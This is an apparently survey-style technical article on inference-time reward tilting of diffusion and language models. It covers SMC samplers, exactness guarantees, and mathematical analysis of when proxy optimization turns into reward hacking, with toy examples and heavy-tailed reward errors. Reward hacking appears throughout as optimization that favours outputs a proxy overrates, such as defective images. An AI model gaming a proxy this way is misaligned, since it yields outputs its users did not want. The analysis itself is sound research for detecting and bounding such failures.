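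The predicted image is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t. If half of them show a fox facing left and half a fox facing right, the prediction is a blur of both, and its reward is a poor guide to the reward of either image. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) accordingly finds this kind of approximation accurate near the end of denoising and poor at high noise. Its sampler gives the estimate no influence at the start and phases it in gradually.

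### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo uses the rough estimates V̂_t of V_t to allocate computation, then corrects for their errors. The sampler starts N particles from random noise, gives each an initial weight of exp(V̂_T/β), and then repeats four operations at every denoising step.

1. Propose. Move each particle one step with the base model. Many methods also nudge it in the direction that raises the estimated value.
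2. Estimate the reward still to come. Predict the clean image from the new x_{t−1} and score it to get V̂_{t−1}.
3. Reweight. Multiply the particle's weight by exp((V̂_{t−1} − V̂_t)/β). If the proposal included a nudge, also multiply by the probability of the step under the base model and divide by its probability under the nudged proposal.
4. Resample. Draw N particles from the current ones with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and reset the weights to be equal. Some samplers do this only when the weights have become very uneven.

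For example, suppose two particles have equal weights at β = 0.25. The estimate for the first rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the estimate for the second falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Their weights become e^0.4 = 1.49 and e^−0.4 = 0.67, so the first gets 69% of the places at the next resampling. Kim and colleagues' sampler, DAS, belongs to this family and gradually increases the influence of the reward.

At the last step, the sampler uses the actual reward of the finished image instead of an estimate. The weights along a trajectory then multiply to exp(r(x0)/β), because each look-ahead estimate is multiplied in once and divided out once. Bad estimates therefore affect how many particles SMC needs to get close to the distribution it approaches as N grows, but not the distribution itself.

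That number can be large. If the estimates identify the good particles only late in sampling, nearly all the weight falls on a few of them, and resampling fills the population with their copies. The copies separate in the remaining steps, but if few steps are left, the final images will look very similar. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* attributes this weakness to samplers whose proposals stay too close to the base model, and it trains a separate look-ahead function to improve the proposals. It also proves that the random error disappears with the best possible look-ahead function.

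### What "exact" can mean

Several of these methods are described as exact or asymptotically exact, but their guarantees differ a lot. Rejection sampling has a random running time, but every image it returns is an independent, exact sample from p*. Soft best-of-n and SMC are exact only in the limit as the number of samples or particles grows. With 16 particles, the image that SMC returns follows a distribution between the base model's and p*, and several images from the same run are not independent.

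A third group of methods steers a single trajectory with estimated look-ahead values and never reweights. They sample exactly only if those estimates are exact. Extra computation helps only if it improves the estimates.

| Method | When the output follows p* |
|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | On every draw, given a valid r_max |
| Soft best-of-n | As n grows |
| SMC with complete weights | As the number of particles grows |
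| Steering one trajectory, no reweighting | Only with exact look-ahead values and the right starting noise |
| Best-of-Poisson | Never exactly, but within a KL of 0.007 for uniform rewards |
| Best-of-n | In general never |

An efficient method is unlikely to have the top row's guarantee for every reward. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) cites recent proofs that exact tilting of diffusion models is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to do it efficiently in all cases.

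### How much do approximate look-ahead values cost?

The exact values satisfy the step-by-step equation above, and estimates usually don't, as *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* notes. Zhu and Lu measure the violation by a number ε, called the Bellman error. At every step, the two sides of the equation may differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε. They study language models that write a text in T steps, and they also assume that the exponentiated estimate changes by at most a factor L in one step. SMC then comes within δ of the target, in the sense that no event's probability is off by more than δ, if the number of particles is at least

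L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ).

The factor with T in the exponent matters most. For T = 50, it is about 340 when ε = 0.02 and about 1.5 trillion when ε = 0.1. The bound on compute grows only polynomially with the length of the text if the error per step is no larger than about 1/T, and much faster if the error is larger.

This formula gives a sufficient number of particles, so a sampler may well need fewer. But Zhu and Lu also prove that, for some problems, any algorithm that can only sample from the base model and query the estimates needs a number of operations that grows like (1 + ε)^(2T/3). Both results assume the worst case over all partial texts, so a look-ahead estimate for images that is bad only at high noise could do better than its largest error suggests.

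Zhu and Lu bound the error of steering a single trajectory by 2Tε. For T = 50 steps and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. They therefore add a Metropolis–Hastings correction, which keeps one finished text, generates another in full, and switches to the new one with a probability that compensates for the errors in the estimates. The number of rounds grows only with log(1/δ), whereas their particle bound for SMC grows with 1/δ.

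For diffusion models, Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated the error exactly in a simple case where the base distribution is Gaussian, the reward is minus the squared distance from a target point, and the sampler estimates the look-ahead value by finishing the image k times. With k = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so on average the sampler follows the gradient of the final reward and pushes too hard while the image is still undetermined. When λ times the base variance equals 1, the exact tilt moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target and shrinks the variance to a third of its base value. The one-sample method moves the mean 108% of the way, past the target, and shrinks the variance to 14%.

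Using more samples helps little, because the output for k samples stays within a distance of order √(log k) of the one-sample output. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead propose weakening the reward early on, using a formula that makes the result exact for a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions.

They also found a failure that weakening cannot fix. Suppose the base model has two equally likely, symmetric clusters, and every output on the wrong side of the midpoint gets the same penalty R. The exact tilt picks the unpenalized cluster with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λR)), which is close to 1 when the penalty is large. The steered sampler picks it half of the time for any finite k, because the reward is constant within each cluster, so its gradient is zero. Taking the best of n steered outputs raises the probability to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, but this depends on n and not on R, so it matches the exact tilt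 only by coincidence.

SMC weights would correct both failures given enough particles, but some errors would remain. In *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling*, Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) split the error of a diffusion SMC sampler into two parts. The random part falls in proportion to 1/√M for M particles, so halving it takes four times as many. The other part is a bias that adding particles cannot remove, because it comes from the starting distribution, the finite step size, errors in the denoising network and approximate weights.

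They illustrated this on a mixture of four Gaussian clusters, where they could compute every quantity exactly. As they added particles, the error kept falling with exact denoising steps but levelled off with approximate ones. Later steps partly erased earlier errors, so errors made early in denoising affected the result less than late ones.

The bound from Strasman and colleagues is consistent with the cancellation of bad estimates in SMC because the two results use different targets and different weights. They compare the output with a tilt of the true data distribution, so every defect of the diffusion model counts as an error. Here, p0 is the distribution that the pretrained model produces with its usual steps, so those defects are part of p0 and of its tilt. The bound also covers samplers with arbitrary approximate weights, whose errors need not cancel. Cancellation requires the complete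 set of weights, including the initial weight and the true reward at the end.

### The starting noise

The initial weight lets SMC avoid the initial value function bias, the error that comes from keeping the usual Gaussian starting noise.

The bias shows up in the two-output example. Suppose there are only two starting noises, equally likely. The first leads to B 20% of the time and the second always leads to A, so the base model still produces B 10% of the time. At β = 0.5, tilting only the steps raises the chance of B from 20% to 65% for the first noise and leaves it at zero for the second. The average is 32%, short of the 45% under p*. The exact tilt also picks the first noise 69% of the time instead of 50%, so it produces B 45% of the time (65% of 69%).

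By the general formula in *WTF?!* (2026), the optimal steps from a fixed starting distribution produce a joint distribution of noise and image with an extra factor of exp(−V_T(x_T)/β). Dandapanthula and Boffi solved the Gaussian case here too. If the correlation between starting noise and final output is about 0.7, and λ times the base variance is again 1, the mean moves halfway to the target instead of two thirds of the way, and the variance shrinks to 37.5% instead of 33%. The one-sample look-ahead estimate has an error of the opposite sign, so the two errors partly offset each other in a sampler that has both.

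The problem disappears if the starting noise has no influence on the final image, because V_T is then the same for every starting noise. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) achieves this with a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds enough fresh noise during denoising to make the final image independent of the starting noise. The paper uses the schedule for fine-tuning, but the same condition applies to steering at inference time. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulation, the required noise level becomes infinite at the start, which makes the calculation unstable at that point. Practitioners therefore tend to use schedules that are not memoryless.

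How much this bias matters depends on the sampler. *DEFT* (2024) argues that the bias is exponentially small for standard score-based diffusion models, because the noising process erases almost all information about the image before denoising begins. That argument applies to samplers that add fresh noise at every step, but not to deterministic ones.

SMC can start from Gaussian noise and still approach p*, because the initial weights lead it to drop unpromising noises. Without those weights, the factor exp(−V̂_T/β) stays in the result however many particles are used. Even with them, most of the Gaussian starting points may be wasted. Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Ψ-Sampler*, observe that earlier SMC methods start this way, and that steering weakens in the late steps because the nudge shrinks along with the noise. Their sampler therefore does much of its computation before denoising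 begins. It runs a Markov chain, a long series of small random moves, through the space of starting noises and favors those whose predicted clean image scores well.

This space has 65,536 dimensions for the image generator FLUX, and standard chains reject nearly every move, so Yoon and colleagues use a chain designed for very high dimensions. It still relies on an image predicted from pure noise, the stage at which such predictions are normally least reliable. Yoon and colleagues argue that the early predictions of newer models are sharp enough to use because these models are trained to follow straighter paths from noise to image.

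## Does exact sampling inherit the reward hacking of the fine-tuned optimum?

It does, whenever the hacking is a property of the optimum itself. The argument has four premises.

1. For a given base model p0, proxy reward r and temperature β, exactly one distribution maximizes the KL-regularized objective: the tilted distribution p*.
2. A perfectly fine-tuned model produces each output with its probability under p*.
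3. An exact sampler with the same p0, r and β also produces each output with its probability under p*.
4. The expected true reward depends only on how often each output appears, whatever program produced it.

The exact sampler and the optimal fine-tuned model therefore have the same expected true reward. If 30% of the fine-tuned model's pictures contain merged limbs, then 30% of the sampler's pictures do too. Variety within a batch is also the same, as long as the pictures are drawn independently. Particles from a single SMC run are not independent.

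Kim and colleagues presented sampling from the tilted distribution as a way to avoid over-optimization. But an exact sampler cannot avoid any over-optimization that exact fine-tuning produces at the same β. If a sampler does better in practice, the reason must be a fault in the training run, a different effective β, or an error in the sampler that happens to help.

Real projects break premise 2 more often than the other premises. Clark and colleagues' basic method has no KL term, so p* is not its target. Training can also break the premise less obviously, by measuring the KL penalty from a reference model that it regularly replaces with the current model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that if every round reaches its own optimum, K rounds at temperature β end at p0 · exp(K·r/β), renormalized, because each round tilts the result of the previous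 one. Ten rounds at λ = 1 are the same as one tilt at λ = 10.

Some developers deliberately update the reference model during training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does so because a fixed reference slows training once the model has improved. A sampler that uses the nominal β and the original base model then has a much milder target than the training run, and will probably show less hacking for that reason alone. It is fairer to compare the two at equal KL divergence from the original base model, because each divergence corresponds to one exact tilt.

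### Imperfect optimizers

Suppose a distribution q falls short of the best possible objective by ε. By the shortfall identity, which *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also derives for language-model training, KL(q‖p*) = ε/β. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any event can differ between q and p*: at most √(KL/2). The average of v can differ by at most that amount times the range of v, meaning its highest value minus its lowest. Therefore

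|E_q[v] − E_p*[v]| ≤ (range of v) · √( ε / (2β) ).

This transfer bound applies to both training runs and samplers. If a training run and a sampler each have a small shortfall, their true rewards are both close to that of p*, and therefore to each other.

The bound weakens quickly as β falls. With v between 0 and 1 and a shortfall of 0.01, the true rewards can differ by at most 0.10 at β = 0.5 and 0.32 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.005 the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. Each unit of divergence from p* lowers the objective by only β, so at low β a distribution can be very far from p* and still score almost as high on the objective.

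This is a weakness of low temperatures that a sharper inequality would not remove. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards of 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one, and argues that when a network cannot represent the ideal distribution, a small β pushes it towards repeating a few valid outputs. For example, suppose half of the base model's outputs are valid, spread evenly over 1,000 answers, and β = 0.01. The maximum of the objective is 0.993. A model that covers all 1,000 valid answers evenly but errs 8% of the time reaches 0.916, while one that always gives the same valid answer reaches 0.924, so training favours the repetitive model.

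Now suppose the validity check is slightly wrong, and ten of the 1,000 answers that pass it are bad. The tilted distribution gives a bad answer 1% of the time. The collapsed model gives a bad answer either always or never, depending on which answer it collapsed to, and the objective has the same value in both cases.

### When does an exact tilt start to hack?

Write E_λ for an average under the tilted distribution with optimization strength λ = 1/β. The expected true reward is a ratio of two sums:

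E_λ[v] = Σ p0(x) · v(x) · exp(λr(x)) / Σ p0(x) · exp(λr(x)).

Differentiating with respect to λ puts an extra factor r(x) into each sum. The quotient rule then gives

slope of E_λ[v] = E_λ[v·r] − E_λ[v] · E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(v, r).

The slope of the expected true reward is the covariance of the true reward v and the proxy reward r under the tilted distribution. Replacing v with r gives the slope of the expected proxy reward, Cov_λ(r, r), the variance of r.

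A variance is never negative, so stronger exact optimization never lowers the average proxy reward, and it raises the average unless all outputs have the same score. A rising proxy reward is therefore not evidence that the outputs are getting better. Hacking starts at the value of λ where the covariance turns negative.

At λ = 0, the covariance is taken under the base model. A developer can estimate it by collecting ordinary outputs, asking people to rate them and comparing the ratings with the proxy. If it is positive, a sufficiently weak tilt will improve the outputs. But the covariance at a higher λ is an average over different outputs, including some the developer may never have seen.

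Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of this change. In their definition, a proxy is a reward function that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. They found reward hacking in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose regulation, and in language-model fine-tuning. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. Faster traffic correlated with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but the correlation broke down after training.

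Their threshold is stricter than a fall in true reward, since a model can be past its peak and still better than the base model. He et al. use the same threshold. For an exact tilt, the expected true reward at λ is its base value plus the integral from 0 to λ of the covariance between the proxy and true rewards. It therefore peaks where the covariance changes from positive to negative, and falls back to its base value where the integral returns to zero.

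If r and v have the same scale, we can also write the proxy r as the true reward v plus an error e = r − v. The slope of the true reward is then Var_λ(r) − Cov_λ(e, r). It is negative when each extra point of proxy reward comes with, on average, more than one extra point of error. Errors uncorrelated with the proxy reward never make the slope negative, however large they are.

### An example with three outcomes

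Suppose a base model makes dull pictures 90% of the time, good ones 9.9% of the time and defective ones 0.1% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the defective pictures score highest. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. Across the base model's outputs, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.95, which most developers would consider very good.

| λ | Dull | Good | Defective | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Covariance |
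|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 27% | 60% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | 0.26 | −0.38 |
| 5 | 2% | 39% | 59% | 1.56 | −0.19 | −0.48 |

When λ is small, the tilt mostly replaces dull pictures with good ones. The true reward peaks at 0.485 when λ is about 2.84. Beyond that, the number of defective pictures grows too fast for the good ones to offset. The true reward falls below the base model's value at λ ≈ 4.39, where hacking begins under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

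Every row is an exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective, with no optimizer error. The divergence from the base model is about 1.2 at the peak and 4.2 at λ = 5.

Rejection sampling gives the same result without any training. At λ = 5, it accepts dull pictures with probability e⁻¹⁰, good ones with probability e⁻⁵ and defective ones with probability 1. From a million base pictures, it keeps about 41 of the 900,000 dull ones, 667 of the 99,000 good ones and all 1,000 defective ones, so 59% of the accepted pictures are defective.

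Soft best-of-n with ten draws at λ = 5 approximates p* less accurately than exact sampling does, but its average true reward is much higher, at about 0.60 compared with −0.19. That is also higher than the reward of the best exact tilt. It returns a defective picture only about 1% of the time, because 99% of its batches contain none. More draws would bring it closer to p* and make its pictures worse. The transfer bound allows for this, since it limits the size of the difference in reward but not its direction. The difference here is 0.8, and the bound is 1.6.

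Moving the reference model also changes the result in this example. One round of exact training at λ = 1 gives an average true reward of 0.22. Five rounds, each using the previous result as the new reference, give the values in the bottom row of the table.

### Which flaws can the tilt reach?

Suppose the base model produces some kind of exploit with probability h, and its proxy reward is higher than that of everything else by Δ. For simplicity, all other outputs have the same reward. After tilting, the odds of the exploit are

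h · exp(Δ/β) / (1 − h).

The exploit takes half of the probability when these odds are 1, which happens at

Δ/β = ln( (1 − h)/h ).

Rarity offers only modest protection against an exploit, because the reward advantage the exploit needs grows with the logarithm of its rarity. An exploit that appears once in a thousand outputs needs Δ/β = 6.9, and one that appears once in a million needs 13.8. Making an exploit ten times rarer raises the required advantage by only 2.3β. In the three-outcome example, good pictures are 99 times as common as defective ones and their proxy reward is lower by 1, so the defective ones overtake them at λ = ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

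The takeover is also quite sudden. For the one-in-a-million exploit, Δ/β = 7 is half the strength required for takeover, but the exploit's share is still only 0.1%. The share then climbs from 10% to 90% as Δ/β goes from 11.6 to 16.0. Someone who lowers the temperature in small steps could therefore see clean pictures for a long time and then suddenly see mostly defective ones.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use the same condition in a model with one good output and many bad ones. The proxy overrates each bad output by the same margin, and the base model produces a bad one with total probability ε. The effect of the tilt doesn't depend on how ε is divided among the bad outputs, so a thousand variants of an exploit, each appearing once in a million outputs, are as dangerous as one exploit that appears once in a thousand.

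In their model, checking the proxy reward's accuracy on base-model outputs can also easily miss its error on bad outputs. If bad outputs have a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of γ, the proxy's mean squared error under the base model is ε(1 + γ)², which is 0.004 for ε = 0.001 and γ = 1. A reviewer who checks 500 base-model outputs has a 61% chance of seeing no bad ones, yet half of the optimum's outputs are bad at λ = 6.9.

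He and colleagues trace hacking to pairs of images that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. In their example, the base model generates both images equally often. In general, a wrong ranking matters only when Δ/β is large enough to outweigh the base model's odds.

An upper limit on the reward prevents tilting from making some rare exploits common. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, tilting can multiply an output's probability by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An exploit that the base model produces once in a million outputs then makes up less than 2.2% of the tilted outputs. A noise pattern that the base model would produce once in 10¹⁰⁰ images would need Δ/β of about 230 to become common, but Δ/β is at most 10 here, so the pattern remains practically impossible.

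This gives a way to recognize reward hacking that is absent from the optimum. Gradient-based training with no KL penalty can find such a pattern because it optimizes only the reward. If such images fill the output of a model supposedly trained at β = 0.1, the model is far from p*, and an exact sampler at β = 0.1 would not produce them.

The same arithmetic also excludes good pictures that the base model rarely makes, which is partly why He and colleagues object to a fixed reference model.

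### Does the true reward turn only once?

In the three-outcome example, the true reward rises to a peak and then falls for good. Khalaf and colleagues stated in 2025 that this kind of regularity is general. Their theorem is about any family of distributions over proxy scores with a single parameter θ, such as λ for the exact tilt or n for best-of-n. It has two main conditions:

- For any two settings, the ratio of the probability of a score under the higher θ to its probability under the lower θ increases with the score. In other words, raising θ shifts probability towards higher scores.
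- The derivative of the log-probability of a score with respect to θ also increases with the score. For the exact tilt this derivative is r − E_λ[r], so the condition holds.

The paper concludes that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the expected true reward is either monotone in θ or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall (hacking), or fall and then rise, which the paper calls reward grokking. The NeurIPS 2025 slides state the claim just as generally, with "at most one extremum" for every method that favours higher proxy rewards more strongly as its parameter increases.

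The claim is false when stated that generally, as an example with four outputs shows. The outputs have unnormalized base probabilities of 1, 10⁻³, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁵, proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The true reward is bounded and non-negative, and an exact tilt meets both conditions.

| λ | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 6.9 | 0.50 |
| 9.2 | 0.83 |
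| 11.5 | 0.50 |
| 13.8 | 0.17 |
| 16.1 | 0.50 |
| 18.4 | 0.91 |

At λ = 9.2, e^λ is about 10,000, so the four weights become 1, 10, 1 and 0.001. The outputs with true reward 1 have a total weight of 10.001 out of 12.001, or 0.83. As λ increases, each output in turn dominates the distribution, and the true reward rises, falls and rises again.

Extremely small weights make the turns sharper but don't remove them. With weights of 1, 0.1, 0.001 and 10⁻⁶, the expected true reward rises from 0.09 at λ = 0 to 0.61 at λ = 3.5, falls to 0.39 at λ = 5.8, and rises again to 0.77 at λ = 8.1.

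Replacing scores with ranks, as Khalaf and colleagues do elsewhere in the paper, doesn't help either. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs in the top 0.1% by proxy score, 0 for the rest of the top 1%, 1 for the rest of the top 10%, and 0 for everything below. The average true reward of best-of-n is 0.73 at n = 25, falls to 0.30 at n = 250, and rises to 0.86 at n = 2,000.

The proof has a fairly subtle gap. It multiplies the true reward by r − E_λ[r], which gives a product that, for a fixed λ, changes sign only once as the score increases. It then applies a theorem by Samuel Karlin on how averaging limits sign changes. Karlin's theorem, as stated in *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021), requires the function being averaged to stay the same while the distribution varies. Here the function changes with λ, because E_λ[r] does.

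### The condition that rescues the claim

Let m(s) be the average true reward of the base model's outputs that have proxy score s. Tilting multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same score by the same factor, so m(s) stays the same at every λ. The expected true reward is therefore the average of m over the tilted distribution of scores, and variation in true reward around m(s) among outputs with score s has no effect on it.

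The claim holds if m, the average true reward at a given proxy score, changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

To see why, take the case where m rises and then falls, and choose any level c. The expected true reward is above c exactly when the sum

Σ w(s) · (m(s) − c) · exp(λs)

is positive, where w(s) is the base probability of score s. Descartes' rule of signs, in its version for sums of exponentials, limits the number of values of λ at which this sum can be zero. There are at most as many as there are sign changes in the coefficients w(s) · (m(s) − c), taken in order of s. Since m rises and then falls, the signs can at most go from negative to positive and back to negative, so the sum has at most two zeros.

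Suppose the expected true reward fell and later rose again. For c just above the bottom of this dip, the sum would go from positive to negative to positive as λ increases, giving two zeros. Two zeros require both sign changes in the coefficients, so the coefficients of the lowest and highest scores must be negative. The lowest score dominates the sum when λ is very negative, and the highest dominates when λ is very large, so the sum must be negative at both extremes. This requires two more zeros, but the sum can have at most two in total, so the dip cannot exist. If m falls and then rises, the same argument works with all signs reversed.

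The general principle behind this is that, in families such as the exact tilt, the average of a fixed function changes sign no more often than the function does. *Growth-Optimal E-Variables and an extension to the multivariate Csiszár-Sanov-Chernoff Theorem* (2024) uses this principle to prove that a certain average has at most one minimum. *Unimodality preservation by ratios of functional series and integral transforms* (2024) gives a version for integrals with any positive weight, so the shape of the base model's score distribution makes no difference.

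The first condition in Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, total positivity of order 2, is too weak for this argument, even with a fixed function. In Karlin's theorem, total positivity of order k covers functions with at most k − 1 sign changes. A function with one peak can cross a level twice, so the argument needs order 3. The exact tilt has total positivity of every order, and so does best-of-n when the base rewards are uniform, so the claim holds for both under the condition on m.

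A proxy that is reliable up to some score and increasingly wrong above it meets the condition. The three-outcome example meets it, as does the synthetic test in which Khalaf and colleagues made the true reward decline only among the highest proxy scores. A proxy with several kinds of error at different scores may not meet it. For example, an aesthetic score might rank dull photographs lowest, then competent ones, then garish ones, with a few excellent ones at the top.

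A developer can estimate m from rated samples at ordinary scores, but the effect of strong optimization depends on m at scores that the base model almost never reaches. The developer therefore can't conclude from a fall in true reward that stronger optimization would only make things worse, or from a recovery that it would be safe. If the true rewards in the four-output example are instead 1, 0, 1 and 0, the expected true reward falls from 0.999 to 0.17 at λ = 9.2, recovers to 0.83 at λ = 13.8, and falls to 0.09 at λ = 18.4.

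## How much harm can an exact tilt do under different reward errors?

A proxy reward can be badly wrong and still never make an exact tilt harmful. Write the proxy as r = v + e, where e is its error. Suppose that v and e are independent under the base model and that each follows a bell curve. An exact tilt of strength λ then raises the average true reward by

λ · Var(v).

This is a straight line with no peak. However large the error is, stronger optimization keeps improving the outputs at the same rate.

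The tilting factor is exp(λr) = exp(λv) · exp(λe). Because v and e are independent, the second factor changes the distribution of e but not that of v. The tilted outputs therefore have the same distribution of true rewards as if the developer had tilted by v itself at the same λ. This holds for any independent error, whether or not it is Gaussian, as long as Z is finite.

Independent error does make the tilt less efficient, though. The average error rises by λ · Var(e), and the KL divergence from the base model is λ² · (Var(v) + Var(e)) / 2. If the error has nine times the variance of the true reward, only a tenth of the proxy's gain is a gain in true reward, and the true reward rises by just under a third as much as it would with a perfect proxy at the same KL divergence.

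### Errors that depend on the true reward

If v and e are correlated but still jointly bell-shaped, the gain becomes

λ · (Var(v) + Cov(v, e)).

The average true reward falls from the start if the covariance between the true reward v and the error e is below −Var(v). The proxy then overrates bad outputs so much that it tends to rank outputs backwards. For example, if v has standard deviation 1, e has standard deviation 2 and their correlation is −0.6, each unit of λ lowers the average true reward by 0.2. Ratings of ordinary outputs would reveal this in advance.

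With bell curves, the true reward can therefore only rise steadily or fall steadily. For it to rise first and fall later, the relation between error and true reward has to change at high scores, as in the three-outcome example, where only the defective pictures had an error.

It might seem enough to require that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a counterexample. Let v follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. When v lies between −1 and 1, the error has mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. Tilting by a perfect proxy would give an average true reward of λ. Tilting by this one gives 0.46 at λ = 1 and 0.49 at λ = 2, and the average never gets past 1, because the highest scores go to middling outputs with lucky errors. (The paper looks at outputs above a rising score threshold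 and gives 0 as the limit of their average true reward. The limit is in fact 1, because outputs near v = 1 need slightly less luck to pass. The point survives, since an independent error of this kind would let the true reward grow without limit.)

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score r above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, exp(tx) · P(r > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. A power law such as P(r > x) = 1/x³, for x above 1, is heavy-tailed, while a bell curve is light-tailed.

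Kwa and colleagues proved that if the base model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can have an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base model as small as you like, both at once. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. Scale down everything else to make room. The boosted outputs score more than t, so they add at least c to the average. With the power law above, this gives:

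| Threshold t | Share of outputs above it | KL from base model | Gain in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.00005 | 1,500 |

If rewards followed a bell curve, a divergence of 0.0003 would raise the average reward by only 0.024 standard deviations. The difference arises because the KL divergence needed to make a rare output common grows with the logarithm of its rarity, and under a power law that logarithm grows far more slowly than the score does.

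In the last row, one output in a million changes. Kwa and colleagues also proved that the average of a light-tailed quantity can rise by almost nothing when the divergence is almost zero. So if the true reward is light-tailed, its average hardly moves. The proxy reward is then enormous, but the outputs are about as good as the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem doesn't imply that the true reward falls below its starting value.

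None of the distributions in the table is an exact tilt. A heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite at every temperature, so there is no tilted distribution for even a perfect sampler or training run to reach. Rejection sampling needs a finite r_max, which this kind of reward doesn't have. Soft best-of-n still runs, but under the power law nearly all the weight goes to the highest of the n scores as n grows, so it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the low-divergence distributions are only one family of high-reward distributions, and that real training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

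This never strictly happens with a real generator, because it has only finitely many possible outputs and so Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes very large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

In that case an exact optimum exists, and it can be just as useless. Suppose one output in a billion is an exploit with a proxy reward of 1,000, while the rewards of all the others follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a KL budget of 0.15, the exact optimum is a tilt of strength λ = 0.016. It produces the exploit 1% of the time, which adds 10 to the average proxy reward. The ordinary outputs are tilted so weakly that their average rises by less than 0.02. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the exploit already makes up half of the outputs at β = 48, or λ = 0.02, before the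 ordinary outputs have improved noticeably.

The error's tail matters in the same way without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, assuming the error and true reward are independent. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true reward, the average true reward returns to the base model's value as the threshold rises, because a very high proxy reward most likely comes from a huge error. If the error's tail is thin enough, a very high proxy reward more often requires a high true reward too, and the average true reward grows without limit.

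They state a similar theorem for the KL-regularized optimum: if the error is independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. The last step of their printed proof assumes the limit it is supposed to establish. The result can be proved directly by splitting the tilting factor, because the error is independent and tilting by r therefore has the same effect on v as tilting by v. However, the tails must be thinner than the theorem requires, because an exponential tail counts as light but makes Z infinite once λ reaches the tail's decay rate.

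### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open language reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments), and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

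Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. A model that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, but its average reward would rise by only 0.03 at most. However, their search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and both reward models are now old.

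In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly describe common open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to create heavy tails artificially. They raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, kept its sign, and trained a small language model on the result. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The score was much steadier under penalties based on Rényi divergences, a family of measures that penalize large increases in an output's probability more heavily than KL does.

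Raising rewards to a power preserves their order but changes the exact tilt drastically. The Rényi penalties also have a different optimum, which multiplies p0 by a power of the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold, rather than by an exponential of the reward. Outputs below the threshold get zero probability. The experiment therefore compares two targets, and reinforcement learning reaches each only approximately.

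*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the gold score eventually falls under stronger optimization, which should not happen if reward errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depend on the true reward, though they allow that the earlier study's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Dependence is plausible for images, where over-saturated colours can raise a preference score while spoiling the picture.

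### Coverage

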